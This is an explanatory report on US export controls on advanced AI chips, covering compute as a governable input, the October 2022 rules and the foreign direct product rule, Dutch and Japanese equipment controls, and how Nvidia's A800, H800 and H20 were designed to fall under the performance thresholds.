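# Export controls on advanced AI chips: the leverage they give the United States over frontier AI, and how it can be lost

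## The inputs to frontier AI and who controls them

Export controls are rules that require a government's permission before certain goods, software or technical knowledge leave the country or pass from one foreign country to another. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them broadly to the advanced chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly to keep those chips from China. The policy depends on the claim that advanced chips are the only input to AI that a government can withhold from another country with some hope of success.

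Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, currently the newest versions of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and a few others. Each is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, which takes months, the developer feeds the network enormous quantities of text, images and code, and a procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the network's output. The developer then runs the finished model to answer requests, a stage called inference that continues for as long as people use the model.

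Both stages consume computing power, or "compute". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) treats data, algorithms and compute as the three technical inputs to AI, with skilled people behind all of them. Compute in turn requires chips, data centres to house them and electricity to run them. The paper judges whether a government can control an input by whether people can be excluded from it, whether it can be detected and measured, and how concentrated its supply is. Exclusion is easier when an input is hard to copy and one user's share leaves less for others.

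### Data and algorithms

A neural network learns language, facts and skills from its training data. Data matters less once the model is in use, because it then works from its weights and whatever the user types or uploads. Developers gather much of their data from public websites, which are open to companies in Beijing and San Francisco alike. They also buy data from firms that pay people to label or write examples. Sastry and colleagues put that market at about $5 billion in 2023, with much of the work going to lower-wage countries. A government can do very little to restrict access to the public web. It could forbid the sale of a private collection, but one leaked copy would be as useful as the original.

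Algorithms include the layout of the network, the procedure that adjusts its weights, and the code that spreads the work over thousands of chips. The layout also determines how the finished model computes each answer. University and company researchers supply these methods, and for years they published most of them. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appeared in a public paper in 2017. Removing such a paper from its website does not retrieve the copies people have already downloaded.

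The US government has tried to stop algorithms from spreading before. In the 1970s it failed to restrict access to RSA, a method of encryption. In the 1990s it classed strong encryption as a munition and limited its export, but the knowledge spread anyway through academic publication and open-source software, and by 2000 the government had dismantled most of the restrictions (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Leading AI developers now publish less about their methods than they did a few years ago, which helps somewhat, but employees who know an unpublished method can still take it with them when they leave. Governments can influence where researchers work by refusing visas or funding scholarships, but civil liberties rightly limit what else they can do. The United States also attracts fewer AI researchers and developers than it did. The number moving there has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017,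 according to Stanford AI Index figures cited by Woodward and Rogoyski.

A finished model is easy to copy. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the best freely downloadable models at around one terabyte, which fits on a single consumer hard drive. If a model stays on its developer's own computers, a government can cut off access to it, provided the developer falls under that government's jurisdiction. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic requiring a licence before the company gave any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, and international access to the more widely used one returned only on 1 July. Cutting off access does not stop another state from training its own model. The United States also no longer controls the export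 of weights as a class. The Commerce Department deleted that control, which it had never enforced, in November 2026, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary of the change by the law firm Holland & Knight.

### Data centres and power

A data centre for frontier AI is an industrial building, sometimes as large as several football fields, with heavy power lines, cooling equipment and fast networks between the machines. Training needs many chips working as one system, so developers put them close together. Inference can run at smaller sites nearer the users. Buildings of this size are hard to hide, although an operator could put one underground or inside another industrial plant. Sastry and colleagues point out that satellite images of the roof don't show what the computers inside are doing. They cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide exceeded 100 megawatts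 in 2023.

Visibility does not help much when so many countries can build data centres. The chip analyst Dylan Patel said on ChinaTalk's January 2025 podcast *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia alone had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly Meta's worldwide capacity at the start of 2024. Woodward and Rogoyski list a Saudi plan for 2,200 megawatts, a European Union plan for four or five sites of about 100,000 processors each, and a geothermal-powered campus in Kenya. The Saudi and European projects still depend on imported chips or American technology.

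Electricity passes part of the test, because each kilowatt-hour can be used only once, and meters record its use. But countries generate their own from whatever fuel they have, and the United States cannot shut down a power station in Inner Mongolia. A power shortage can slow a country's AI build-out, including America's, without giving other countries leverage over it.

### Chips

An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions in parallel. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images on screens. The number and speed of a developer's chips determine how large a model it can train in a reasonable time, how many people it can then serve, and how long the model can work on each request.

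Nobody can copy a chip by downloading it. A chip running one company's job is unavailable to others, and whoever holds it can cut off a user by disconnecting the network or the power. Officials can count chips and look up their speed. The supply chain also has few companies at key steps. Sastry and colleagues put the share of Nvidia, an American company, at more than 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre GPUs. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a manufacturer of other companies' designs), made about 90 per cent of the chips produced for outside customers at the finer manufacturing grades in 2020, and Samsung made the rest. ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and took decades and billions of dollars to develop. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024)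 compares the AI chip supply chain with nuclear goods, the classic object of export control. Each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three.

| Input | Can others copy it? | Can outsiders see it? | Does use leave less for others? | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Yes, at almost no cost | Rarely | No | Very many |
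| Algorithms | Yes, once published | Rarely | No | Many companies and universities |
| Chips | No | Yes, in large clusters | Yes | One to three firms at many steps |
| Data centres | No, but many can build one | Mostly | Yes | Builders in many countries |
| Power | No, but many can generate it | Yes, at this scale | Yes | Utilities in every country |

Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties they assess, and no other input "high" on any. They favour governing AI through compute, and the ratings are their own judgement, based on market shares from 2020 to 2023. Still, the ordering seems hard to dispute. How much this helps the United States in particular is more open to dispute, since two of the three dominant firms are foreign. Washington depends partly on allied governments and partly on the foreign direct product rule, which extends US law to foreign-made goods produced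 with American technology.

Customers can also use AI chips without possessing them. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND who co-wrote the 2024 paper, said on ChinaTalk that, unlike missiles, AI chips don't need to be in anyone's basement. Customers can access them remotely from another continent, so an export control that applies only to shipments of chips may not cover this use at all.

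### How many chips a frontier model takes

Engineers measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it performs. Belfield puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, ten thousand times as many as GPT-2. As of September 2024, he considered any run above 10²⁶ operations larger than any yet carried out. Developers' spending has grown quickly since, so 10²⁶ is probably low for a leading model of late 2026, but it is a convenient round figure.

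Suppose a developer wants to finish such a run in 90 days on Nvidia H100s, the chip that serves as the common unit for comparing AI hardware. The speed of an H100 follows from a figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026): a new US limit of 12 million units of processing performance equals about 750 of them. That works out at roughly 1,000 trillion operations a second per chip, when each number takes up 16 bits. No cluster reaches its rated speed, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Assume that they do useful work at 40 per cent of it. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds, so:

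- Work per chip: 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ operations
- Chips for the run: 10²⁶ ÷ (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 32,000

The developer needs about 43,000 chips at 30 per cent utilisation and about 26,000 at 50 per cent, so the assumption matters, but the run requires tens of thousands of chips either way. On 750 chips, the limit in the American rule, the same run would take more than ten years. A run ten times larger needs ten times as many chips.

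The cost depends on whether one counts buying the hardware or using it for a single training run. Woodward and Rogoyski call a cluster of 100,000 GPUs the working unit of frontier compute in 2026. Relying partly on a consultancy's estimates, they put its price at $3 billion to $5 billion and its power demand at 130 to 180 megawatts. In proportion, a cluster of 32,000 chips would cost $1 billion to $1.6 billion and draw about 42 to 58 megawatts. Heim gave a similar estimate on ChinaTalk, saying the hardware would probably cost $1 billion. He put the cost of compute for a model of 10²⁶ operations at $100 million or more, which is lower because a 90-day run uses up only a small part of the hardware's working life.

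The largest sites are now bigger than this example assumes. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that Colossus 2, the data centre of Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, has about 550,000 current accelerators. Even if each were only as fast as an H100, they would complete the example's training run in under six days at the same utilisation. The same paper gives estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars for training programmes at the 2026 frontier, and projections of one to three billion per model for late 2027. The United States and China together control about 90 per cent of the computing power that companies use to develop and run frontier systems.

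Training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, according to Barnett, while running a single copy takes only a few. A chip shortage therefore limits a country's ability to train new models and to serve millions of users, but it does much less to stop a small group from running one copy of a model it already has.

### The vocabulary of export control

A licence is official permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants or refuses licences for AI chips. It also writes and enforces the rules, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. They cover exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers between parties within a foreign country.

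Whether a seller needs a licence can depend on the item, its destination, its intended use and the buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which began the present regime, created categories for high-performance chips (3A090) and computers that contain them (4A090), and required a licence to send either to China. A seller may also need a licence for otherwise uncontrolled parts if the buyer wants them for a Chinese supercomputer. The Entity List names organisations to which nobody may supply controlled items without a licence, and a committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments decides who goes on it.

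BIS adopted a "presumption of denial" for most license applications under the 2022 chip controls, meaning that it refuses a license unless the applicant shows a strong reason to grant one. It reviews some other applications case by case.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also needs to find out where goods have gone, so its officers have to visit buyers abroad, which a host government can prevent. Under the policy in its *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), BIS puts a company on the Unverified List if the host government has blocked a check for 60 days. After another 60 days of obstruction, BIS can move the company to the Entity List.

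US export rules sort countries into lettered groups. The most important one for chip controls is Country Group D:5, the 22 countries under a US arms embargo. They include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea; Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also lists Belarus, Cuba and Iraq. Macau is not in the group, so recent chip rules name it separately.

### What the controls are for

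American officials have given more than one account of the purpose of the chip controls. In September 2022, three weeks before the first broad chip rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies. For advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible" (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022).

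The grounds stated in the rule itself were narrower. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military decisions, to design and test weapons, including nuclear ones, and to track its own citizens. The bureau wanted to restrict China's access to advanced computing for those purposes, but it required a licence for shipments to any buyer in China. This was partly because of "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of joining civilian and defence industry, which in the bureau's view makes it harder to tell which items serve a forbidden use. When the bureau later described its tighter rules of October 2023, it again referred to chips "critical for military advantage".

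By January 2025 the emphasis had widened to the rest of the world. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's statement that new worldwide rules would keep the most advanced AI technology from adversaries while the United States continued to share its benefits with partners. Nvidia objected that the rules risked "squandering America's hard-won technological advantage". The Trump administration kept both aims. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" where earlier documents used "artificial intelligence", the government commits itself to promoting American technology abroad for legitimate commerce and preventing uses that threaten national security. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House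 committee on China, was blunter about the competitive aim, saying in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race."

How much chip smuggling matters depends on the aim of the export controls. If the aim is to keep computing power from the Chinese military, a few thousand smuggled chips in the wrong laboratory count as a failure, however far ahead American companies remain. But they matter little next to clusters of 100,000 chips if the aim is a large lead in frontier AI. Chip controls look better suited to this second aim. Sastry and colleagues favour governing compute but concede that it probably cannot deal alone with dangerous uses that need little compute, such as specialised military AI.

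All of these aims concern who has computing power, and none is to slow or restrain AI itself, which would take a different kind of leverage. To use chips as leverage against a rival state, the United States only needs to make them scarcer and more expensive for that state's companies, or offer to ease the controls in exchange for something it wants. Restraining AI development in general would mean restricting American companies too. The regime Barnett sketches would ban training runs above a set size in every participating country, gather all large clusters into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory onwards, and let rival states verify one another's compliance. Belfield suggests offering access to advanced chips as a reward for accepting inspection.

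Both kinds of leverage depend on the same few chip suppliers, and using the first may weaken the second. Nvidia can still sell American developers the chips it cannot sell in China, so the total number of chips does not necessarily fall. An embargo also gives a country a strong reason to build its own chip industry, and a later agreement would have to track each new supplier. Woodward and Rogoyski find a precedent in satellite navigation, where the mere possibility that the United States would deny access to GPS in a crisis led Europe, Russia and China to spend tens of billions of dollars on their own systems.

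## The October 2022 rule: how US law reaches chips made abroad

Nvidia designs its AI chips in California, but they are mostly made in East Asia, on machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. An H100 may never pass through an American port, so American officials can't count on stopping it there. They rely instead on the foreign direct product rule and on allied governments.

### One chip's route through the supply chain

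Nvidia's engineers describe the circuit in code. Design software turns the code into a layout of transistors and wires and checks it for errors before anyone pays to make the chip. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Nvidia owns no chip factory, so it sends the layout to TSMC, which builds the circuit on silicon discs called wafers, one layer at a time, over about three months.

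A lithography machine projects a pattern onto the wafer for each layer of a chip. EUV machines print the finest layers. ASML assembles them in the Netherlands, but their light source comes from its subsidiary in San Diego, which was once an independent American company called Cymer. The source makes EUV light by hitting droplets of molten tin with a laser. German companies supply the laser and the mirrors.

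Between exposures, other machines lay down thin films (deposition), cut away what the design doesn't need (etching) and check for defects (inspection). American and Japanese companies dominate the market for this equipment. TSMC then cuts up the wafer and mounts each good processor on a thin, densely wired slice of silicon, beside several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feed it data. In 2023, TSMC did not have enough capacity for this last stage, called advanced packaging, which limited Nvidia's output.

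The table's foundry shares are estimates by the research firm TrendForce for the second quarter of 2026, from The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The HBM shares are from Counterpoint Research for the same quarter, reported in Korean by 박 (2026) in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*. The other shares are approximate.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Market share | Home government |
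|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | Over 90% of data-centre GPUs | United States |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | About three-quarters together | United States; Germany for Siemens |
| EUV lithography | ASML | 100% | Netherlands |
| Deposition and etching | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Most of the market together | United States; Japan for Tokyo Electron |
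| Inspection | KLA | More than half | United States |
| Fabrication for outside customers | TSMC, Samsung, SMIC | 72.5%, 5.9%, 5.4% | Taiwan, South Korea, China |
| HBM | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | 50%, 33%, 18% | South Korea; United States for Micron |
| Advanced packaging of AI chips | TSMC | Most | Taiwan |

The foundry figures cover chips of every grade, so they understate TSMC's share of AI processor production. Buyers of HBM have somewhat more choice than they did a year earlier, when SK hynix had 64 per cent of the market and Samsung only 15, but both companies are under South Korean jurisdiction.

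An advanced factory needs nearly every type of machine in the table, and an extra etching machine can't make up for a missing inspection machine. The American, Dutch and Japanese governments could therefore each cripple a new factory by withholding the machines their companies make. The United States has more of these machines under its jurisdiction than any other country, but it makes no EUV systems and, compared with Taiwan, very few advanced chips.

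### The trial run on Huawei

Until 2020, US export law did little to restrict chips that TSMC made for Chinese customers. In May 2019 BIS put Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and phones, on the Entity List with 68 of its foreign affiliates, and added 46 more that August. The listing covered anything "subject to the EAR", which means American goods wherever they are and some foreign goods. Foreign goods qualified if their controlled American content exceeded the "de minimis" share of their value (25 per cent for most goods going to China), or if they met the foreign direct product rule, which was then much narrower.

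A processor from a Taiwanese factory normally did neither, even when engineers had designed it with American software and TSMC had made it on American machines. Huawei's chip-design arm, HiSilicon, therefore kept sending its designs to TSMC.

BIS moved to stop this in May 2020. Its notice, in the Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020), gives two examples. In the first, Huawei designs a chip with American software, and the design becomes subject to US law. In the second, a foreign foundry makes a chip to Huawei's design on equipment derived from American technology. The foundry needs a licence to deliver that chip to Huawei, even if a non-American company built the equipment. Foundries could still deliver chips they had started before 15 May if they shipped them by 14 September. TSMC took no new orders from Huawei after the rule came out.

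The May rule applied only to chips that Huawei had designed, so Huawei could still buy a phone processor that another company had designed for general sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended that option on 17 August. Its *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) required a supplier to get a licence if it knew that its product would go into anything Huawei made, bought or ordered, or that Huawei had any part in the sale. In *Commerce Simplifies—But Expands—the Foreign Direct Product Rule for Huawei*, the law firm Paul Hastings interpreted this as an attempt to "fully and completely cut Huawei off" from chips with any link to American technology.

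TSMC had commercial as well as legal reasons to comply. American customers buy most of its output, and its factories need a steady supply of American spare parts and service. BIS had found that it could stop a foreign factory from supplying Huawei, and two years later it applied the same method to China.

### The controls of 7 October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) brought the new rule into force in stages. The controls on chipmaking equipment took effect on 7 October, those on work by Americans on 12 October, and those on chips and supercomputers on 21 October. BIS invited comments only after issuing the rule, arguing that the matter was too urgent to wait.

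The chip control covered processors that exceeded limits on speed and on the rate at which they exchange data with other chips. By itself, it would have worked only temporarily, because China could respond by making its own chips. BIS therefore created a new category, 3B090, for certain machines used in advanced chip factories, most of them for deposition.

The rule also added a much wider control on factories. Nobody could supply any item subject to the EAR, even an ordinary one, without a licence if they knew it would help a plant in China make advanced chips. For logic chips, which do the computing, "advanced" meant the 16- or 14-nanometre grade or finer, and the rule set separate limits for memory. BIS would presume denial for Chinese-owned factories, but it promised to review applications case by case for factories owned by companies from the United States or friendly countries. Samsung,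 SK hynix and TSMC all had such plants in China.

For the control on supercomputer parts, BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that could perform 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations a second) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. That is about the volume of a room 15 metres by 20 with a four-metre ceiling. A few thousand H100s would reach the threshold.

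BIS also required anyone sending a wider range of foreign-made goods to 28 Chinese organisations to get a licence. These organisations were already on the Entity List and included seven national supercomputing centres and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek. BIS explained that many supercomputer parts use American technology but are made abroad, so ordinary export controls would miss them. The Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 supercomputers, which US officials believed China used for nuclear weapons work, contained American processors.

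In the most unusual control, BIS told "US persons" that they needed a licence to support the development or production of advanced chips in China, even if every item involved was foreign. A US person is an American citizen or permanent resident, a company organised under American law, or anyone physically in the United States. Support included shipping goods, arranging for others to ship them, and servicing machines already in place. An American engineer working for a Dutch or Japanese company could therefore break US law by repairing a Dutch or Japanese machine in Shanghai.

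The legal basis for this was indirect. Congress had authorised controls on Americans' involvement with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and foreign military intelligence, but had not mentioned chip factories. These controls usually applied only when the person knew what the goods were for. BIS argued that advanced chips could contribute to such weapons and that China's military-civil fusion made the end use too hard to establish, so Americans should ask for permission in every case. One commenter on the rule said that no allied government had made the same argument to its own citizens. In 2023 BIS loosened the control to make it easier for Americans to work for companies from closely allied countries.

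BIS expected about 1,700 extra licence applications a year. About 1,600 would be for chips and related computers, 50 for the listed equipment, and 25 for supplies to advanced factories. Counting applications could understate the importance of the equipment controls, because a single machine processes wafers for many years.

To limit the immediate disruption, BIS also let companies from outside China and the other restricted countries keep assembling and testing advanced chips at Chinese sites until 7 April 2023, as long as the final customers were elsewhere.

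### From a Taiwanese factory to a US licence

Without a direct product rule for advanced chips, TSMC could have supplied a Chinese customer from Taiwan much as it had supplied Huawei. A reorganisation earlier in 2022 had put all direct product rules in the part of the export regulations that defines what they cover. The Federal Register (2022) notice explained that these rules determine whether a foreign-made item falls under US export law. Whether the item needs a licence is decided separately.

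Suppose TSMC has made processors as fast as the H100, and a company in Shanghai wants to buy them. Under the November 2024 version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, the seller would have to answer four questions.

1. Did American technology produce the chip? The answer is yes if the chip is the "direct product" of certain software or technology under US control. It is also yes if the factory, or a "major component" of it, is itself the direct product of such American technology. A major component is any equipment essential to producing the item, including testing equipment, so one American inspection machine on the production line can be enough.
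2. Is it the right kind of product? It has to be an advanced chip in category 3A090, a computer containing such chips, or one of a few related items.
3. Does the seller know that it is going to a restricted destination or buyer? In 2022 this meant China. By 2024 the rule covered many more countries, as well as any company in the world with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. The Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company would count. "Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, so the seller can't avoid the rule by taking care not to ask.
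4. Does this item need a licence for this buyer? A separate section of the regulations requires one for advanced chips going to China.

The answer to each question is yes, so TSMC would need the US government's permission to ship the chips from Taiwan to mainland China. If the buyer were a Japanese company in Osaka, the answer to the third question would be no, and this version of the rule would not apply to an identical chip from the same production line.

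Suppliers at the start of the chain often can't tell who the final buyer will be. BIS wrote a model certificate that a supplier can use to warn the next company that the goods would fall under US law if they went to certain buyers or destinations. Using it is optional, and BIS does not consider it a sufficient check. The system therefore relies heavily on distributors asking who their customers are and getting truthful answers.

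A Chinese company that could not buy H100s might design a rival chip and pay TSMC to make it, as Huawei had done with phone processors. The October 2022 rule therefore covered design files too. If a company headquartered in China used US-controlled software to develop the technology for an advanced chip, it needed a licence to send that technology abroad for production. A foundry that received the files without a licence could not lawfully make the chip. BIS justified this by citing earlier Chinese-designed chips that had ended up in military use.

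### Why Washington needed The Hague and Tokyo

The October 2022 rule restricted foreign chipmaking machines much less than foreign chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security had no general direct product rule for such equipment until it added new rules in December 2024. ASML and Tokyo Electron could therefore keep selling many machines to advanced Chinese factories, as long as American parts stayed below the de minimis threshold and no US person helped. Applied Materials and Lam Research could not, so their foreign competitors stood to gain the business.

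The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) answered 43 sets of comments on the rule, in which many companies objected that the United States had acted alone even though Congress had expressed a preference for controls agreed with other countries. BIS replied that the security concerns were too urgent to wait and that it expected the Wassenaar Arrangement to adopt the controls later. Wassenaar is a group of 42 states that coordinates controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. It was unlikely to adopt the controls, because it decides by consensus and Russia is a member. American officials instead negotiated directly with the Dutch and Japanese governments, which both announced controls in the first half of 2023.

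Japan's export controls on chipmaking equipment took effect on 23 July 2023. They cover 23 types of equipment for wafer cleaning, deposition, heat treatment, lithography, etching and inspection. Japanese companies can use a simpler procedure for exports to 42 friendly countries and territories, but need individual permission for everywhere else, including China. The Dutch rule, which took effect on 1 September, requires a licence to export certain deposition machines and ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, starting with the NXT:2000i. DUV machines print coarser patterns than extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, but a factory can use them to make finer features by exposing the same layer several times.

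The Dutch government has withheld a licence to ship ASML's EUV systems to China since 2019, after pressure from the US government. Ansari writes that the American controls extend to these machines, but the Dutch refusal has been decisive.

The Dutch and Japanese controls are only partly aligned with the American ones. Neither government named China as the target. Both listed particular machines and kept the right to decide each license application on its merits, with no published presumption of denial. The American rule also covered the work of American citizens and unlisted goods bound for an advanced chip factory, and the allied controls had no real equivalent of either provision.

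Servicing is probably the most important of these differences, because chipmaking machines need constant maintenance and replacement parts. It also lets exporters see what happens to the machines. When one commenter warned that Chinese foundries might resell machines to military chipmakers, BIS replied that equipment companies usually have staff on site.

The lists also differed. Two slightly older ASML machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, fell outside the Dutch rule, although factories could use them for fairly advanced chips. In October 2023 BIS covered them itself by reducing the de minimis threshold for that class of machine to zero, so that any controlled American part brought the machine under US law if it was going to an advanced Chinese factory. BIS exempted machines from countries that controlled them under their own law. In September 2024 the Dutch government began to require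 licences for both models, which meant that it again decided whether they could be exported.

If an ally declines to follow US controls at all, the United States can accept that the ally's companies will take the sales American firms have lost, and that China will still get its machines. Alternatively, it can apply its own law to the ally's products. This works best when the product depends on an American component, as ASML's EUV machines depend on their American light source, and hardly at all when the product contains no American technology.

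Imposing American rules on an ally's companies can also provoke political resistance. The ally can forbid its companies to obey, as the European Union has done with some American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, though not with chip controls. BIS evidently preferred to bargain. Its direct product rules of December 2024 exempted equipment from the Netherlands, Japan and other countries with comparable controls, so an ally could avoid American oversight of its companies' exports by adopting most of the American policy itself.

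### Designing out American technology

Foreign companies can also respond by removing the American technology that brings them under US law. In May 2020, just after BIS extended its rule to foundries working for Huawei, the law firm Skadden (2020) warned that the change could lead foreign chipmakers to look for non-American equipment. Many commenters on the October 2022 rule made a similar argument. They said foreign firms would "design out" American components because using them had become a legal liability. They argued that American suppliers would then lose sales and eventually their technological lead, and that the controls would become less effective as fewer foreign products contained American technology.

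BIS accepted that the danger was real and said it had adjusted the rules to reduce it. Officials would consider how easily a customer could replace an American product before refusing a licence. Companies in allied countries received general permissions that gave them time to adapt. BIS also rewrote parts of the equipment list. It narrowed an entry covering certain machines for depositing tungsten after a commenter pointed out that factories had used tungsten deposition for more than two decades, for much older grades of chip, and that such machines were available outside the United States. It widened another entry after learning that the original text covered one way of plating wafers with cobalt but not another that produced the same result.

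These corrections are sensible, but they don't show that companies have stopped designing out American products. A better reason to doubt the argument, at least for the most advanced foundries, is how much they would have to replace. A single essential machine derived from American technology can be enough to bring a factory's advanced chips under the rule. TSMC could spend a great deal of money replacing nine out of ten such machines and still need the same licences. It would also have to replace American design software and KLA's inspection machines, while continuing to sell mostly to American customers. TSMC's record market share in 2026, six years after Skadden's warning, suggests that it has not lost its position by complying, though market share doesn't show whose machines it is buying.

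The ordinary de minimis rule counts American content by value, so a Japanese or European equipment maker may be able to get a machine below the threshold by replacing only some of its American parts. If the threshold is zero, partial replacement no longer helps, and the company has a stronger incentive to replace every American part. That incentive should be strongest for older types of machine, where good alternatives already exist, and weakest for something like the EUV light source, which has no substitute.

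## The A800, H800 and H20: chips designed to stay under the limits

Nvidia is an American company, so it can't escape US export law by removing American technology from its chips, but it can design chips that the law allows. The rules define which chips are too powerful by setting limits on a few numbers from a chip's data sheet. Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 to fall just under those limits while keeping as much as possible of what Chinese customers wanted.

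### The 2022 test: speed and links

The October 2022 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a licence to sell a chip to China only if the chip reached the limits on both calculating speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips.

For the first limit, BIS multiplied a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each value it processes. Chips generally do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, so the result is about the same for both. A chip could reach the limit of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

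A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security tidied up this measure and named it total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies it by 2 because each step contains two operations. Manufacturers usually count both operations in their advertised speeds, so TPP is normally the advertised speed times the bit length. If a chip works at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result.

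Brochures also give speeds for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the multiplications by zero. The rule ignores these speeds, which are typically twice as high as the dense ones. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) puts the H200, a version of the H100 with better memory, at 13 times the speed of the H20, but it compares the H200's sparse speed with the H20's dense speed. The ratio of their dense speeds is 6.7.

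The second limit was 600 gigabytes a second of total traffic, in both directions, over all of a chip's connections except those to its memory. These connections matter most in training, when thousands of chips work on one model and must constantly combine their results.

BIS seems to have set both limits around Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip before the H100. The A100's TPP is 4,992, 4 per cent over the limit, and its main link runs at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia slowed the link to 400 and sold the result as the A800. It did the same to the H100, whose link runs at 900, to make the H800. Getting the H100 under the TPP limit instead would have meant cutting its calculating speed by about 70 per cent. The rule also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the faster connection, so a restriction that customers could undo with software would not have been enough.

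Slower links between chips leave them idle until data arrives, but engineers can reorganize a training run so that less data moves between chips, as the Chinese company DeepSeek later did on H800s. BIS concluded in 2023 that some chips its rule didn't cover "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it did.

### The 2023 test: speed and density

BIS replaced the test on 17 October 2023. It dropped the limit on links and kept the TPP limit of 4,800, which by itself was enough to stop the A800 and H800, as Fierce Electronics reported. But buyers could get around a limit on each chip's speed by ordering more, slower chips. BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) describes this measure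 as "designed to preempt future workarounds".

These are the thresholds for chips that companies design or market for data centres:

| TPP | Performance density | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Needs a licence |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Needs a licence |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Seller must notify BIS |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Seller must notify BIS |
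| Any other combination | | Free of this control |

After a notification, BIS had 25 days to decide whether the sale could go ahead or needed a licence.

If Nvidia had divided the H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, which is under 4,800. Each would still need a licence, though, because a quarter of the speed on a quarter of the silicon gives the same density as the H100, 19.4. If Nvidia had divided it into ten, each chip would have a TPP of 1,583, and the control would not apply at any density. The buyer would then need ten packages, ten sets of memory and many more connections to match the performance of one H100.

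Only silicon with modern, "non-planar" transistors counts towards the area, so a designer can't lower a chip's density by attaching a large, cheap piece of older silicon. All of the modern silicon counts, including any part the designer has switched off.

The next table applies both tests to Nvidia's chips. The H20's speed and memory bandwidth come from Architects' Tech Alliance's *Analysis of Nvidia's China-Specific Cut-Down GPUs*, and the H100's come from Chip Guest. The other hardware figures are Nvidia's specifications for the versions with the fastest links and, in the case of the A100 and A800, with 80 gigabytes of memory. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second.

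| | A100 | A800 | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed | 624 | 624 | 1,979 | 1,979 | 296 |
| Bit length | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| TPP | 4,992 | 4,992 | 15,832 | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Die area (mm²) | 826 | 826 | 814 | 814 | 814 |
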